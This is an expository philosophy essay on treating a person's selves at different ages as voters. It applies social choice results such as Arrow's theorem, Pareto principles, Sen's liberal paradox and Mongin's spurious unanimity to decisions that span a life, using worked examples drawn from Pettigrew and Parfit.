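# Treating a Person's Successive Selves as Voters: Social Choice Within One Life

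## One person, many voters: the model

What a person wants at 30 can conflict with what they will want at 70, and many decisions made at 30 have their effects at 70. In *Choosing for Changing Selves*, Pettigrew (2018) gives the case of Fernando, whose pension scheme offers to send 10% of his payments to effective charities once he retires. If he opts in, he can't opt out later. Fernando thinks charity matters and would like to sign, but he knows that by the time he retires he will prefer to give the money to his children. If he is 30 when the form arrives and 70 when the payments start, he may be certain about what he wants at both ages and still not know whether to sign.

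Under the standard theory of rational choice, people should pick the option with the highest expected utility, which is the sum of the values they place on the possible outcomes, each weighted by how likely they think it is. Fernando values the outcomes differently at 30 and at 70, and the theory doesn't settle which values he should use. He could use the ones he has when he decides, the ones he will have when the decision takes effect, the ones he holds for longest, or some mixture.

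One way to model the mixture is to treat the person at each time as a separate voter and ask how to combine the votes. This makes it a problem in social choice theory, which List, in *Social Choice Theory*, describes as the study of collective decision procedures, which turn many individuals' votes, preferences or judgments into one outcome for the group. Here the individuals are stages of one life and the group is the person.

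### The parts of the model

A self, or time-slice, is a person as they are at one time or stage of life, with the preferences they hold then. The alternatives are the options the selves rank, usually whole courses of life or long stretches of one. Each self has an ordering of the alternatives, which is a complete and transitive ranking that may contain ties. Complete means that the ranking covers every pair of alternatives. Transitive means that if x ranks at least as high as y, and y at least as high as z, then x ranks at least as high as z.

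Suppose someone is choosing between a career in the city (C), a life on a farm (F) and a life of travel (T), and their tastes change as follows.

| Age | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | C | F | T |
| 50 | F | T | C |
| 70 | T | C | F |

The whole table is a profile, which is a list with one ordering for each self. This profile contains a majority cycle, in which majorities prefer x to y, y to z and z to x. An aggregation rule is a procedure that turns every admissible profile into one ranking, or one choice, for the person. It has to give an answer for this table and for the others the person might have had, since nobody knows in advance how their tastes will develop.

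List points out that a rule, mathematically, is an assignment of an outcome to each possible profile, so the possible rules can be counted. Three alternatives have six strict orderings, so three selves can produce 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 profiles without ties. If the combined ranking may contain ties, it can take 13 forms. That gives 13 to the power of 216 possible rules, a number with 241 digits. Most of them are absurd, such as one that puts travel first whenever all three selves put it last. Because there are too many rules to inspect one at a time, social choice theorists write down conditions that a reasonable rule should meet and then prove which rules, if any, meet them all.

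Familiar voting rules carry over easily to selves. Majority rule counts each self once. A dictatorship, in the technical sense, follows one self whatever the others prefer, so "always do what I wanted at 30" is a dictatorship of the 30-year-old. A weighted rule gives some selves more votes than others. The combined ranking doesn't have to match any row of the table. Pettigrew treats it as the attitude of the person as a "corporate entity" made up of their selves, much as we might ask what climate scientists as a body believe about sea level rise when individual scientists differ.

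### Who votes, and on what

Several decisions come before any counting, and they can change the result.

The most basic question is how long a self lasts. Mitrouchev and Buonomo (2023), in *Identity, ethics and behavioural welfare economics*, model an individual as a finite collection of temporal selves and use a hundred in their example, while the table above has three. To see why the number matters, suppose the person holds the first ranking from age 22 to 47, the second from 48 to 59 and the third from 60 to 71. With one vote per stage of life, travel beats the city by two votes to one. With one vote per year, the same person's early ranking has 26 votes and the other two have 12 each, so the city beats travel by 26 to 24. Weighting the three selves by duration gives the same result as counting years, so choosing how finely to divide a life is partly choosing weights. That choice is fairly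 arbitrary, since tastes rarely change at an exact age. Another question is when the selves start voting. Mitrouchev and Buonomo suggest that childhood selves might have no authority, but note that people differ about which period of their own life was the mature and reasonable one.

The electorate is the set of selves whose preferences count, and whether it includes past selves is a separate question. Another of Pettigrew's characters, Blandine, wanted for years to play in a band, then lost the desire completely and committed herself to particle physics. She later receives two offers on the same day, one to join a new band and one to study physics. The band has years of support if her past selves count, but may have none if only her present and future selves do. Similarly, suppose the person in the running example is now 50. The selves at 50 and 70 both rank travel above the city, so they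 are unanimous on that pair unless the 30-year-old self, who disagrees, also votes.

Future selves raise a harder problem because the choice may affect who they are. Pettigrew's Aneri, choosing between police training and a conservation job, expects that police work would make her value conformity more than she does now. The usual framework assumes a fixed set of individuals, but Aneri's set of selves depends on which job she takes. The running example avoids this problem by assuming that the same three selves exist, with the same three rankings, whichever life the person leads.

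The table makes sense only if each self ranks whole lives, including years that are already past or far ahead. At 70, a "city career" is mostly over or was never begun. If each self ranked only the years it had left, the 30-year-old and the 70-year-old would be ranking different things, and the profile would have no common list of alternatives. People seem to have preferences about past and distant years too. Someone at 70 can wish they had farmed, and someone at 30 can dread an old age spent in hotels.

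A more modest proposal would give each self a say over only its own years. This settles some conflicts but doesn't work as a general solution, because the years of a life depend on each other. Erik can pay £50 now for a trip to a theme park when he is ninety. He would love the rides today but probably won't then, and the conflict disappears if the ninety-year-old makes the choice. But a surgeon at 50 needs to have trained at 25, and if Fernando signs at 30, he has decided for the man of 70. In most of the decisions that cause trouble, one self can't arrange its own years without arranging another's.

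Finally, a self's ranking can already include concern for the other selves. Someone might object that the 30-year-old's preferences, all things considered, already give the 70-year-old's wishes whatever weight the 30-year-old wants to give them, so there is nothing left to aggregate. Pettigrew says this objection would be correct on a "constructivist" reading of decision theory, where a person's preference ordering is fundamental and theorists derive utilities from it. He instead takes a "realist" view, where preferences follow from a person's more fundamental beliefs and values. On that view, it makes sense to ask what the 30-year-old values before any deference to later selves. This is also the natural reading for the voting model, because if a self had already adjusted its ranking to suit the others, the others' wishes would be counted twice.

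The realist picture also shows that preferences depend on beliefs as well as values. Two selves might rank farming differently only because the older one has learned how early the cows need milking. The younger self would then have reason to take advice, and voting seems irrelevant. The example assumes that the selves agree on what each life would be like and differ only in how much they like it.

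### Rankings and strengths of preference

The table gives ordinal information. It shows that the person at 30 prefers the city to the farm, but not by how much. Cardinal information also includes strength of preference, which a utility function represents by assigning each alternative a number, so that a larger gap between two numbers means a stronger preference.

Pettigrew compares utility to temperature. Celsius and Fahrenheit describe the same temperatures with different numbers. 20°C is twice 10°C, but the same temperatures in Fahrenheit, 68 and 50, don't have that ratio. So "twice as hot" has no meaning here, and neither does "twice the utility". Comparisons of gaps still hold when the scale changes, so it is meaningful to say that the difference in utility between one pair of options is twice the difference between another pair. Formally, a utility function *U* carries exactly the same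 information as *U′* = α*U* + β for any positive number α and any number β.

Discarding the gaps can matter a lot. Pettigrew constructs two groups of three voters who evaluate two options, *a* and *b*. The voters in each group could also be three selves of one person.

| | Voter 1 | Voter 2 | Voter 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First group, *a* | 10 | 4 | 7 | 7 |
| First group, *b* | 1 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
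| Second group, *a* | 5 | 1 | 6 | 4 |
| Second group, *b* | 4 | 10 | 4 | 6 |

In both groups, the first and third voters prefer *a* and the second prefers *b*. The two profiles contain identical rankings, so any rule that uses only rankings must treat them alike. But the average favors *a* in the first group and *b* in the second, because in the second group the voter who prefers *b* cares far more than the other two.

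Averaging requires not only cardinal utility for each voter but also a common scale for all the voters' numbers. Suppose the second voter's numbers in the first group are multiplied by 20, so that *a* gets 80 and *b* gets 100. This is a legitimate change of scale and leaves that voter's preferences unchanged. But the average for *a* is now about 32.3 and the average for *b* about 34.7, so *b* wins. Unless we can match units of the 30-year-old's utility to units of the 70-year-old's, the average depends on an arbitrary choice of scale.

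Kenneth Arrow, the economist who founded the modern theory in the mid-twentieth century, thought comparisons of this kind between people were meaningless, so he worked with orderings. Amartya Sen disagreed, at least where the aim is to judge how well off people are. List argues that ordinal inputs are easier to justify when the aggregation rule is a voting method than when it is a way of evaluating welfare. Combining the selves within one life can be understood either way. If the question is which self has a say, a ranked ballot seems about right. But if we are asking which life would be better for the person overall, it seems strange to ignore that one self would be miserable and another only mildly disappointed. Pettigrew holds that comparisons between the selves of one person are possible, and he averages their utilities instead of combining their rankings.

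### Conflict over time and conflict at one time

A person can also be divided at a single moment. *Faustian Agents* (Vienneau, 2010) quotes the complaint of Goethe's Faust: "Two souls, alas, do dwell within this breast." Vienneau applies the line to people who rank outcomes along several dimensions at once and have no common measure for them. Economists similarly describe a far-sighted "planner" and a short-sighted "doer" within one person. The doer wants to eat the cake at the same moment that the planner wants to refuse it.

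The mathematics is much the same whether the voters are a person's motives or the person's selves at different ages, since one can write down a profile of either. But Faust's two souls have the same memories and face the same future, and he can weigh their claims against each other at the same time. The 30-year-old and the 70-year-old never exist at the same time, so the younger has to guess what the older will want and make choices that the older must live with. Mitrouchev and Buonomo accept that a planner and a doer may coexist at any moment, and they use "temporal selves" to mean selves that exist at different times.

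Some cases fall in between. Sebo (2014), in *Utilitarianism, Multiplicity, and Liberalism*, discusses people whose attitudes vary with their situation, such as someone who wants to have an affair while around friends but not while around family. He classes this as conflict across time, which is strictly correct. But the same two outlooks return every week, whereas the 30-year-old's outlook mostly does not return once it is gone.

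### Where the idea comes from

Much of the early work on the divided self was about conflict at a single time, or inner conflict in general. Elster's collection *The Multiple Self* (1986) gathered essays by philosophers, psychologists and economists, including Donald Davidson, George Ainslie and Thomas Schelling. Several of the essays were on self-deception. The chapter closest to the voting model is "Goethe's Faust, Arrow's Possibility Theorem and the Individual Decision-Taker", in which Ian Steedman and Ulrich Krause applied Arrow's theorem to a single person. As the title suggests, their decision-taker has several souls at once rather than in succession.

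Kavka (1991), in *Is Individual Choice Less Problematic than Collective Choice?*, challenged the assumption that groups have trouble forming coherent preferences while individuals mostly do not. His question applies to any conflict within a person, whether or not it comes from change over time. Binder (2019), in *Plural Identities and Preference Formation*, formally models a person who derives one overall preference from several identities held at the same time. Change over time enters this model only through one condition, on what should happen when the mix of identities shifts.

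The successive version has a somewhat separate history. In a 1994 passage that Mitrouchev and Buonomo quote, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman described a person's history as "a succession of separate selves, which may have incompatible preferences", and asked which of them should have authority over what happens later. Heilmann (2010), in *Rationality and time*, modelled the decision-maker as a series of different but interconnected selves, and used how closely they were connected to interpret how much a person discounts the future. Pettigrew's book (Oxford University Press, 2019) is entirely about change over time and explicitly treats the problem as one of aggregation. He came to it through deciding whether to adopt a child, knowing that parenthood might well change what he valued.

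Mitrouchev and Buonomo decline to aggregate the preferences of a person's successive selves. They expect any such scheme to amount to an arbitrary ethical rule about whose preferences count, and they think one first has to say what makes the 30-year-old and the 70-year-old the same person.

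## Are successive selves enough like separate people?

The argument for giving a person's successive selves a vote has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A person's preferences at different times can conflict.
2. A preference has no special authority merely because the person holds it now.
3. When claimants of equal standing disagree about something they share, they should settle it by a fair rule.
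4. So a person whose preferences conflict over time needs an aggregation rule.

Few people deny the first premise, but some apparent conflicts turn out not to be real. Perhaps Erik wants enjoyment at both 30 and 90 but expects theme park rides to stop providing it. Pettigrew calls this kind of reply the "Unchanging Utility Solution". It suits Erik better than Fernando, who disagrees with his older self about who should get the same money. Even if we say that both of Fernando's selves want to do what matters most, they still disagree about what that is.

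The second premise is more controversial. Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) describes a "Present-aim Theory", under which people have most reason to do whatever best achieves the aims they have at the time. On that theory, Fernando should sign at 30 because he wants to then. Pettigrew's *Dementia, decision-making, and changing selves* (2023) takes the opposite view, that the selves together make up the person, "none more so than another". But Pettigrew still lets the present self give its own values some extra weight, so he accepts the premise only in the sense that the present self doesn't decide alone.

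Someone could accept both of these premises and still resist the conclusion. Sebo argues that utilitarians should tolerate disagreement within themselves for the same reasons that they should tolerate it between people. A divided person suffers from conflict but can also try out different ways of living, divide labor between parts of themselves, contain harm and learn from themselves. Sebo concludes that people shouldn't impose a unified set of values on themselves. This view treats selves much like people without merging their rankings. But toleration works best when each party can go its own way, and Fernando's selves still need a joint decision because he can tick only one box on the form.

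A fair rule might also be something other than aggregation, such as a lottery or taking turns. Selves already take turns, because each makes the decisions while it exists. But an earlier self can deprive later ones of their turns, as Fernando does with his irreversible signature.

### Conflict inside one person

The comparison with groups would look misguided if individuals had no problem of this kind. People who think they don't usually argue that economists can study an individual's choices directly and, if those choices meet certain consistency axioms, can represent the person as maximizing expected utility. This seems to provide a way to measure what the person values.

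Kavka challenged the step from choices to values, partly by appealing to the internal prisoner's dilemma. In an ordinary prisoner's dilemma, each of two parties does better by refusing to cooperate, whatever the other does, yet both do worse if both refuse than if both cooperate. If a person's competing motives stand in this relation, the person may end up with an outcome that is worse, by the standard of every one of those motives, than another available outcome. The person's choices would then be a poor guide to their values. Moreh (1993) questioned whether such dilemmas exist, and Kavka (1993) defended them in *Internal Prisoner's Dilemma Vindicated*.

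Parfit gives an example that he says is true of himself. At each moment he best achieves his present aims by wasting no energy on being tidy, but because he is never tidy, he achieves less at each moment. With made-up numbers, suppose that tidying takes 3 units of effort today and saves 1 unit on each of the next seven days. Each day's self does better by not tidying. But if every day's self tidies, then from the eighth day on each one spends 3 units and saves 7 because of the previous week's tidying, a net gain of 4.

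The first few selves are a problem for the parallel. Nobody tidied before the first day, so that day's self loses 3 by tidying and gains nothing from earlier tidying. The selves on the second and third days also lose overall. Two prisoners can both gain from cooperating, but nobody can compensate the first day's self. Parfit answers that untidiness may frustrate what he was trying to achieve on the first day, since a project begun on Monday can fail in a messy office on Friday. So the early selves gain from cooperation only if they care about what happens later.

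If Kavka is right, we can't assume that one person's choices already express a coherent overall preference, but it doesn't follow that their successive selves should vote. A policy of tidying every evening would solve Parfit's problem, and some philosophers think such plans and policies make voting between selves unnecessary.

### Other times and other people

Parfit's broader comparison starts from a challenge by the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick. Egoists ask why they should give up their own happiness for the greater happiness of someone else. Sidgwick thought one could equally ask the egoist, "Why should I sacrifice a present pleasure for a greater one in the future?" Parfit develops this into an analogy between "I" and "now". Anyone deciding what to do asks what *I* should do *now*, and Parfit argues that a theory of rationality should treat the two words alike.

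Two theories treat successive selves and separate people alike. Sidgwick's principle of Rational Benevolence requires impartiality between people and between times, while the Present-aim Theory allows people to favor both themselves and the present. The Self-interest Theory, under which people should make their own lives go as well as possible overall, allows them to favor themselves over others but not today over next year. Parfit argues that its defenders can't easily justify allowing the first preference while forbidding the second.

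This is awkward for the voting model, which has the same hybrid structure. Fernando's 70-year-old self gets a vote on the pension, but his neighbor doesn't. If the analogy between times and people is exact, we need a reason to include one and exclude the other. But Parfit himself says the analogy holds only at a formal level, because particular times do not resemble particular people.

A defender of the model could appeal to morality instead of rationality. Pettigrew writes of "something akin to a moral duty" to one's other selves. Parfit considers a boy who takes up smoking and hardly cares that he may suffer for it fifty years later. He writes that "like future generations, future selves have no vote," and concludes that people ought not to do to their future selves what it would be wrong to do to others. But a duty not to harm someone is much weaker than a duty to give them a say. For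 example, I must not give my neighbor lung cancer, but I don't have to let my neighbor vote on my career.

The older Fernando seems to get a vote because the pension is his too. So the model requires selves that are separate enough to have competing claims but close enough to share a life. Showing that they resemble strangers would undermine the reason for giving the older Fernando a vote.

### Can a later benefit make up for an earlier sacrifice?

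The political philosopher John Rawls objected that utilitarianism "does not take seriously the distinction between persons". If I suffer so that you can benefit, your benefit doesn't compensate me, whereas a benefit to me at 40 does seem to compensate me for suffering at 20. This "separateness of persons" is a serious objection to treating selves as voters, since fairness between selves may not matter if the same person receives all the benefits and burdens.

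Parfit imagines imposing some hardship on a child, either for the child's own greater benefit in adult life or for a similar benefit to a younger brother. Most people think it matters which of them benefits. Doctors treating an unconscious patient likewise choose the operation with the least total suffering, even if it all falls within one period, and nobody thinks this is unfair to the patient during that period.

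Parfit's answer relies on what he calls the Reductionist View of personal identity, on which a person's continued existence consists in physical and psychological continuity and involves no deeper fact. Direct psychological links, such as memories, intentions and character traits, come in degrees. If only weak links connect the child to the adult, the adult's benefit may compensate the child less than we assumed, so principles of fairness might apply within a life. But Parfit thinks the same view also makes it more plausible to give those principles less weight everywhere, because the boundaries between people become less deep too. He doesn't claim that these two effects settle the matter, so his account supports the third premise less than it first seems to.

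The compensation argument also has a limit that matters more for voting, which is that it works best when the selves agree on what counts as a benefit. In Parfit's example, a young Russian socialist will inherit vast estates and wants to give the land to the peasants. He expects his ideals to fade, so he signs a document that gives the land away and can be revoked only with his wife's consent. He asks her to promise never to consent, whatever he says later. If he got the land back in middle age and enjoyed it, it would be strange to say that his enjoyment compensated the young man, who thought that keeping the land was wrong. Many of the conflicts that motivate the voting model are like this one.

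A later self can sometimes repay an earlier one by respecting its wishes. Pettigrew considers someone with dementia who wants to leave their estate to charity, though their earlier selves wanted it to go to family. Those earlier selves made sacrifices to build up the estate, so perhaps the later self owes it to them to give their wishes some weight. He finds this less convincing for a lifelong atheist who asks for a priest when dying, since it isn't clear that the earlier selves' sacrifices create such a debt.

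### Voters who never meet

Unlike voters in a committee, a person's selves at 30 and 70 can't argue, make deals or change each other's minds. In this respect, they are more like separate generations than like neighbors. People alive today can't bargain with people born in 2200 either, but we don't usually conclude that those people have no claims on us.

Only one self can act at a time, so Pettigrew compares the present self to the head of a university department. The job rotates, and each holder may favor their own projects somewhat but has obligations to the other members. The comparison explains how one member can act for all. But colleagues can complain to the head or refuse to cooperate. A person's 70-year-old self can't do either to their 30-year-old self, so any rule the selves "adopt" depends on each self's willingness to follow it.

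Neighboring selves also overlap. Fernando on Tuesday has nearly all of Monday's memories, habits and opinions, while two members of a committee have separate minds even if they agree about everything. Parfit compares talk of successive selves to the way historians divide a nation's past into Anglo-Saxon, Medieval and Tudor England. He lets the speaker choose where one self ends and the next begins, and says that such talk suits only lives with sharp breaks. He thinks we should describe gradual changes by talking directly about degrees of connection.

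### How many selves are there?

Voting requires a definite number of voters, or at least definite weights. Suppose someone prefers living abroad to living at home throughout their thirties, and the reverse throughout their forties and fifties. The result depends on how we divide the years, as it did in the earlier choice between the city and travel.

| Division of the life | Votes for abroad | Votes for home |
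|---|---|---|
| One self per decade | 1 | 2 |
| Ten selves in the thirties, one in each later decade | 10 | 2 |
| One self per year throughout | 10 | 20 |

Home wins by two votes to one if each decade counts as one self. Dividing only the thirties into three or more selves reverses the majority, though nothing about the person has changed.

The uneven division in the second row could follow from a sensible criterion, though it may look like cheating. Parfit suggests that we might speak of a new self after a significant change of character, beliefs or style of life. Perhaps this person repeatedly changed career, religion and friends in their thirties, while always wanting to live abroad, and then stayed much the same for twenty years. On that criterion, their thirties contain more selves. But it seems odd that a period should get more votes because the person was unsettled during it.

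The natural fix is to divide a self's weight among the shorter selves we split it into, so that their weights add up to the original. The totals then stay the same as long as the shorter selves all have the original self's preference between the two options. With weights equal to years, home gets 20 and abroad gets 10 under all three divisions.

Measures other than length can also add up in this way. Suppose the person is deciding at 30 and weights each year by its psychological connection to the present, giving 1 to each year in their thirties, 0.5 in their forties and 0.25 in their fifties. Abroad then gets 10 and home gets 5 + 2.5 = 7.5, so abroad wins however we cut the decades into selves. Additive weights solve the cutting problem, but someone still has to choose the measure. They also mean giving up "one self, one vote", which is where the comparison with separate people is weakest,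 because describing the same people differently doesn't give a country more citizens.

### Conflicting standpoints without separate people

Defenders of the model can fall back on the weaker claim that aggregation mathematically requires several conflicting rankings, but not a different person behind each one. Marginal Revolution's *Popularizing Arrow’s Theorem II* (2010) notes that Arrow's theorem applies to any mechanism for aggregating rankings, whether or not they come from voters. Binder's model of a person with several identities is an example.

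The weaker claim makes it harder to justify counting an identity that the person has abandoned. Binder counts only the identities that the person identifies with, and Blandine no longer identifies with the musician she once wanted to be. Her indifference wouldn't cancel the musician's claim to be counted if the musician were a separate person, but we need some further reason to count a standpoint that nobody now occupies.

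If we can supply that reason, Arrow's theorem survives. As List states it, no method for combining the preferences of two or more individuals over three or more alternatives satisfies five seemingly plausible conditions. The proof uses only the rankings, but the conditions may be less compelling within one person. One condition rules out a dictator, and although dictatorship over other people is unjust, letting one standpoint prevail within a life might just be good judgment. This is harder to accept when standpoints are narrow, since it would be strange for the preferences someone held one Tuesday to settle the rest of their life. Binder credits David Kelsey with discussing this problem.

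The Pareto principle also still applies, and may even become easier to defend, because if every standpoint favors x over y, there is no standpoint left from which to favor y. Majority cycles remain possible because they depend only on rankings and weights, but the democratic argument for giving each voter an equal say no longer applies. Averaging utilities still requires a common scale. The results on discounting require only that preferences change with the date.

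Results about who belongs to the electorate depend more on treating selves like people. We can ask whether a choice wrongs a future self by preventing it from existing, but if selves are only standpoints, it is hard to see how anyone could wrong one that nobody will ever have. Strategic voting also changes, because a standpoint can't misreport its preferences. Only the person making the decision can do that, by misdescribing what they want now or expect to want later.

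## When all of a person's selves agree

If every self prefers one life to another, it seems that the person's combined ranking should too. Conditions of this kind are called Pareto principles, after the economist Vilfredo Pareto. For selves, they come in three versions:

- **Weak Pareto:** if every self strictly prefers x to y, the combined ranking puts x above y.
- **Pareto indifference:** if every self is indifferent between x and y, the combined ranking ties them.
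- **Strong Pareto:** Pareto indifference holds, and if every self ranks x at least as high as y and at least one strictly prefers x, the combined ranking puts x above y.

Suppose someone at 30 doesn't care whether they retire to the coast or the mountains, but at 50 and 70 they prefer the coast. Weak Pareto doesn't apply, because the self at 30 is indifferent, but strong Pareto ranks the coast higher.

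It matters that strong Pareto requires "at least as high" and not merely "no lower", because the looser wording produces cycles when some options are incommensurable, as Hedden shows in *Parity and Pareto*. Suppose a person prefers the city to the farm at 30, the farm to travel at 50, and travel to the city at 70, and no self can compare any other pair. No self opposes any of these preferences, so the looser principle ranks the city above the farm, the farm above travel, and travel above the city. The voting model avoids such cycles by assuming that every self has a complete ordering.

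The three principles settle little when selves disagree. In the running example of the city, the farm and travel, the selves disagree about every pair of lives, so all 13 possible combined rankings satisfy all three principles. Of the 216 profiles that three selves can produce without ties, 102 likewise contain no pair on which all three agree. Adding selves makes agreement rarer. If each self were equally likely to prefer either of two options, independently of the others, three selves would agree a quarter of the time and ten selves about once in 500. Real selves are more alike than that, but people don't need an aggregation rule for questions on which their selves agree.

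The principles also don't cover some agreements. In an example from Pettigrew, ten miners are trapped in one of two shafts. Blocking the shaft they are in saves all ten, blocking the other kills them all, and blocking neither saves nine. One rescuer is certain the miners are in shaft A, and the other is certain they are in shaft B. Both think blocking one of the shafts is better than blocking neither, but if we give their beliefs equal weight, blocking neither saves nine miners in expectation and blocking either shaft saves only five. Similarly, someone who at 30 wants to spend all their savings on a farm, and at 70 wants to spend them all on travel, might reasonably split the money. Both selves think another option is better than splitting, but they disagree about which, so Pareto doesn't rule splitting out.

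### Three selves who each indulge once

Even so, selves who act in turn can reach an outcome that violates weak Pareto. Suppose three selves all want to see an old house restored, and each can take money from the restoration fund once to buy something it enjoys. Each self gains 4 when it does this and loses 3 each time another self does.

| Other selves who indulge | Payoff from indulging | Payoff from abstaining |
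|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 0 |
| One | 1 | −3 |
| Two | −2 | −6 |

Indulging is better by 4 in every row, yet each self gets −2 if all three indulge and would get 0 if none did. Acting in sequence doesn't help. The last self does better by indulging whatever the earlier selves did, so the second self can't get it to abstain by abstaining first. For the same reason, the first self can't get the later two to abstain.

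The example works only if earlier selves lose something when later ones indulge. If the first self didn't care whether anyone finished the house, and the second didn't care what the third did, universal indulgence would give the three selves 4, 1 and −2. Two of them would then prefer it to universal restraint, so the complaint would not be unanimous. The example therefore applies to long projects that a person cares about throughout, and less clearly to habits like overeating, where most of the harm falls on later selves.

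There are eight possible patterns of indulgence, and so 28 pairs to compare. Weak Pareto ranks only one of these pairs, placing universal restraint above universal indulgence. This rules out what the selves actually do, but it doesn't determine what the person should do instead. For instance, if the first two selves indulge and the third abstains, the payoffs are 1, 1 and −6, and weak Pareto doesn't rank this below universal restraint.

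### Authority over one's own years

Each self in this game controls its own period. This control can't settle conflicts in which one self's years depend on another's, and a result by the economist Amartya Sen shows that problems can arise even when each period can be arranged separately.

Sen (1970) showed in *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal* that respect for unanimous preferences can conflict with even a little individual liberty. In his example, which Futility Closet's *The Liberal Paradox* (2020) retells, there is one copy of a racy novel. Prude would most like nobody to read it, but would rather read it himself than let Lewd read it. Lewd would most like Prude to read it, but would rather read it himself than have nobody read it. If each man decides whether he himself reads it, Lewd reading it ranks above nobody reading it, which ranks above Prude reading it. But both men would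 rather Prude read it than Lewd.

The same thing can happen between two selves. Suppose someone could spend a year abroad at 30, at 60, or never. At 30 they are adventurous, and think the year would do the most good at 60, when they expect to be set in their ways. At 60 they are cautious and would rather never go, but if they had to go, they would choose 60 over 30 because their career would be secure by then.

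| Age | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | Go at 60 | Go at 30 | Never go |
| 60 | Never go | Go at 60 | Go at 30 |

If each self has authority over its own period, the 30-year-old can rank going at 30 above never going, and the 60-year-old can rank never going above going at 60. Both selves prefer going at 60 to going at 30, so weak Pareto puts going at 60 above going at 30, which completes a cycle. In practice, the person goes at 30 and stays at home at 60, though both selves would have preferred the reverse. The 30-year-old could offer to stay at home on condition that the 60-year-old goes. But once the 30-year-old has stayed at home, the 60-year-old does better by staying at home too.

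In *The effect of unconditional preferences on Sen's paradox*, Dougherty and Edward (2022) describe the paradox as a conflict between weak Pareto, minimal liberalism, and either transitivity or the existence of a best option. Minimal liberalism requires that at least two individuals each have the final say over at least one pair of options. The conflict arises only for some preference profiles, so the paradox also depends on requiring the rule to handle whatever preferences people have.

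Rizvi (2001), in *Preference Formation and the Axioms of Choice*, applies the paradox to how a single person forms preferences. Economists usually take preferences as given and assume that they satisfy axioms such as transitivity, or at least acyclicity, which rules out cycles of strict preference. Rizvi argues that forming preferences is a version of Sen's problem within one person, so the resulting preferences won't generally satisfy these axioms. He reinterprets Sen's conditions for one person, defends them as reasonable, and gives examples meant to show that they conflict in natural situations. He concludes that people are likely to have the standard kind of ranking only in straightforward cases.

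For successive selves, the conditions would be that the rule accepts any profile, satisfies weak Pareto, and gives at least two selves each the final say over some pair of lives. The last is the easiest to reject. We have moral reasons to let Lewd choose his own reading even if everyone else minds. But a self has power over its own period mainly because no other self is there to act, and this doesn't show that its choice should be final in the person's combined ranking. If we drop this condition, the person can rank going at 60 above going at 30 without contradiction. A practical difficulty remains, because the 60-year-old still has to choose to go.

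Another solution is for one self to set aside its preferences about the other's years. If the 30-year-old's wish for a trip at 60 doesn't count, the selves no longer unanimously prefer going at 60 to going at 30. But people often care a lot about how the rest of their life goes, and the voting model was meant to account for that.

### Agreement for opposite reasons

Mongin (2015), in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, argues that the Pareto principle is not always safe, even when it applies, partly because preference and welfare can differ. Someone can prefer to go on smoking although stopping would be better for them on the whole. All of a smoker's selves might share this preference, but their agreement would not make smoking good for the smoker. Broome (1991), in *Weighing goods*, similarly calls the principle "an ill-begotten hybrid" because it is meant to connect individual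 preferences with general good. He thinks we should connect preferences with what should come about, or individual good with general good. So if the aggregation rule is meant to give each self a say, their preferences are the right input, but if it is meant to find the best life for the person, unanimous preference is only evidence of what is best.

Mongin's main objection concerns agents who share a preference for good but different reasons. For example, everyone in a poor country with old traditions might want a bridge to a rapidly modernizing neighbor. One group wants it because they expect foreign business to end the traditional way of life. The other group loves that way of life and expects the bridge to bring a little convenience and change nothing else. Mongin calls this "spurious unanimity" and thinks it gives an outside organization no reason to fund the bridge. The organization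 could have a reason only by siding with one group, and the Pareto principle gives no basis for choosing between them.

Pettigrew's "Date Night" example illustrates this kind of agreement with numbers. It involves two people choosing a restaurant, but the figures work equally well for two selves. Suppose someone considers at 30, and again at 40, whether to live in a city flat (*a*) or a village house (*b*) from the age of 60. A railway station may open in the village before then.

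| | Chance of station | Flat, station opens | Flat, no station | Village, station opens | Village, no station | Flat overall | Village overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At 30 | 10% | 3 | 2 | 10 | 1 | 2.1 | 1.9 |
| At 40 | 90% | 4 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 3.7 | 2.9 |
| Averages | 50% | 3.5 | 1.5 | 6.5 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 4 |

The last two columns give expected utilities. At 30, for example, the flat is worth 0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.1. Both selves prefer the flat. The 30-year-old would love a village with a station but doubts that one will open. The 40-year-old expects the station to open, and would prefer the village only if it didn't.

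The bottom row averages the two selves' beliefs and utilities separately, then uses those averages to calculate expected utilities of 4 for the village and 2.5 for the flat. On the averaged utilities, the village is much better than the flat if the station opens and equally good if it doesn't, so the village has the higher expected utility unless the station is certain not to open. If the two selves' utilities share a common scale, it is hard to defend the flat merely because both selves chose it, since each relied on a belief the other rejects.

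Mongin thinks spurious unanimity can also occur without any uncertainty. Suppose someone wants, both at 30 and at 60, to move to the town where their family lives, knowing that this means giving up their profession. At 30, leaving the profession is worth 5 to them and living near family is worth −2. At 60, the values are reversed. Both selves gain 3 from moving, for opposite reasons. But this looks more like a fair bargain than a mistake, and every weighted average of the two selves' utilities favors the move. Mongin argues that the selves' agreement isn't by itself a reason to move, but he accepts that their shared judgment may be right.

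### Can weak Pareto survive?

A theorem Mongin proved in 1995 generalizes the problem. Suppose each self maximizes expected utility, and we want the combined ranking to obey the same axioms of rational choice as the selves do and to satisfy a Pareto principle. If the selves differ enough in both beliefs and utilities, weak Pareto forces the combined ranking to adopt one self's probabilities or one self's utilities. Mongin calls either result a dictatorship, using the word more loosely than usual. With strong Pareto, no combined ranking meets both requirements.

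The station example helps to show why. The obvious way to satisfy Pareto is to average the selves' overall evaluations, which gives the flat 2.9 and the village 2.4. But this gives the 40-year-old's tastes nine times the weight of the 30-year-old's if the station opens, because the 40-year-old thinks it is nine times as likely to open as the 30-year-old does. If the station doesn't open, the weights are reversed. So the person might prefer a gardening holiday if the station opens and an opera holiday if it doesn't, which the standard axioms forbid because the station makes no difference to either holiday.

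Mongin reports that most writers respond by giving up Pareto and keeping the axioms. But there are several ways to defend Pareto.

One reply is to drop the demand that the combined ranking obey the axioms. This seems reasonable for a society, which may not need the coherent preferences of a single agent. Pettigrew rejects it even for societies, because he thinks any preference ordering must obey the axioms to be coherent. The reply is weaker still for selves, since their combined ranking is supposed to guide one agent.

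Defenders could also adopt the constructivist view of decision theory, on which preferences are fundamental and no conflicting reasons underlie the selves' agreement. But when someone rejects the village at 30 because no train will stop there, and at 40 because one will, it is hard to believe that these reasons are only a mathematical convenience.

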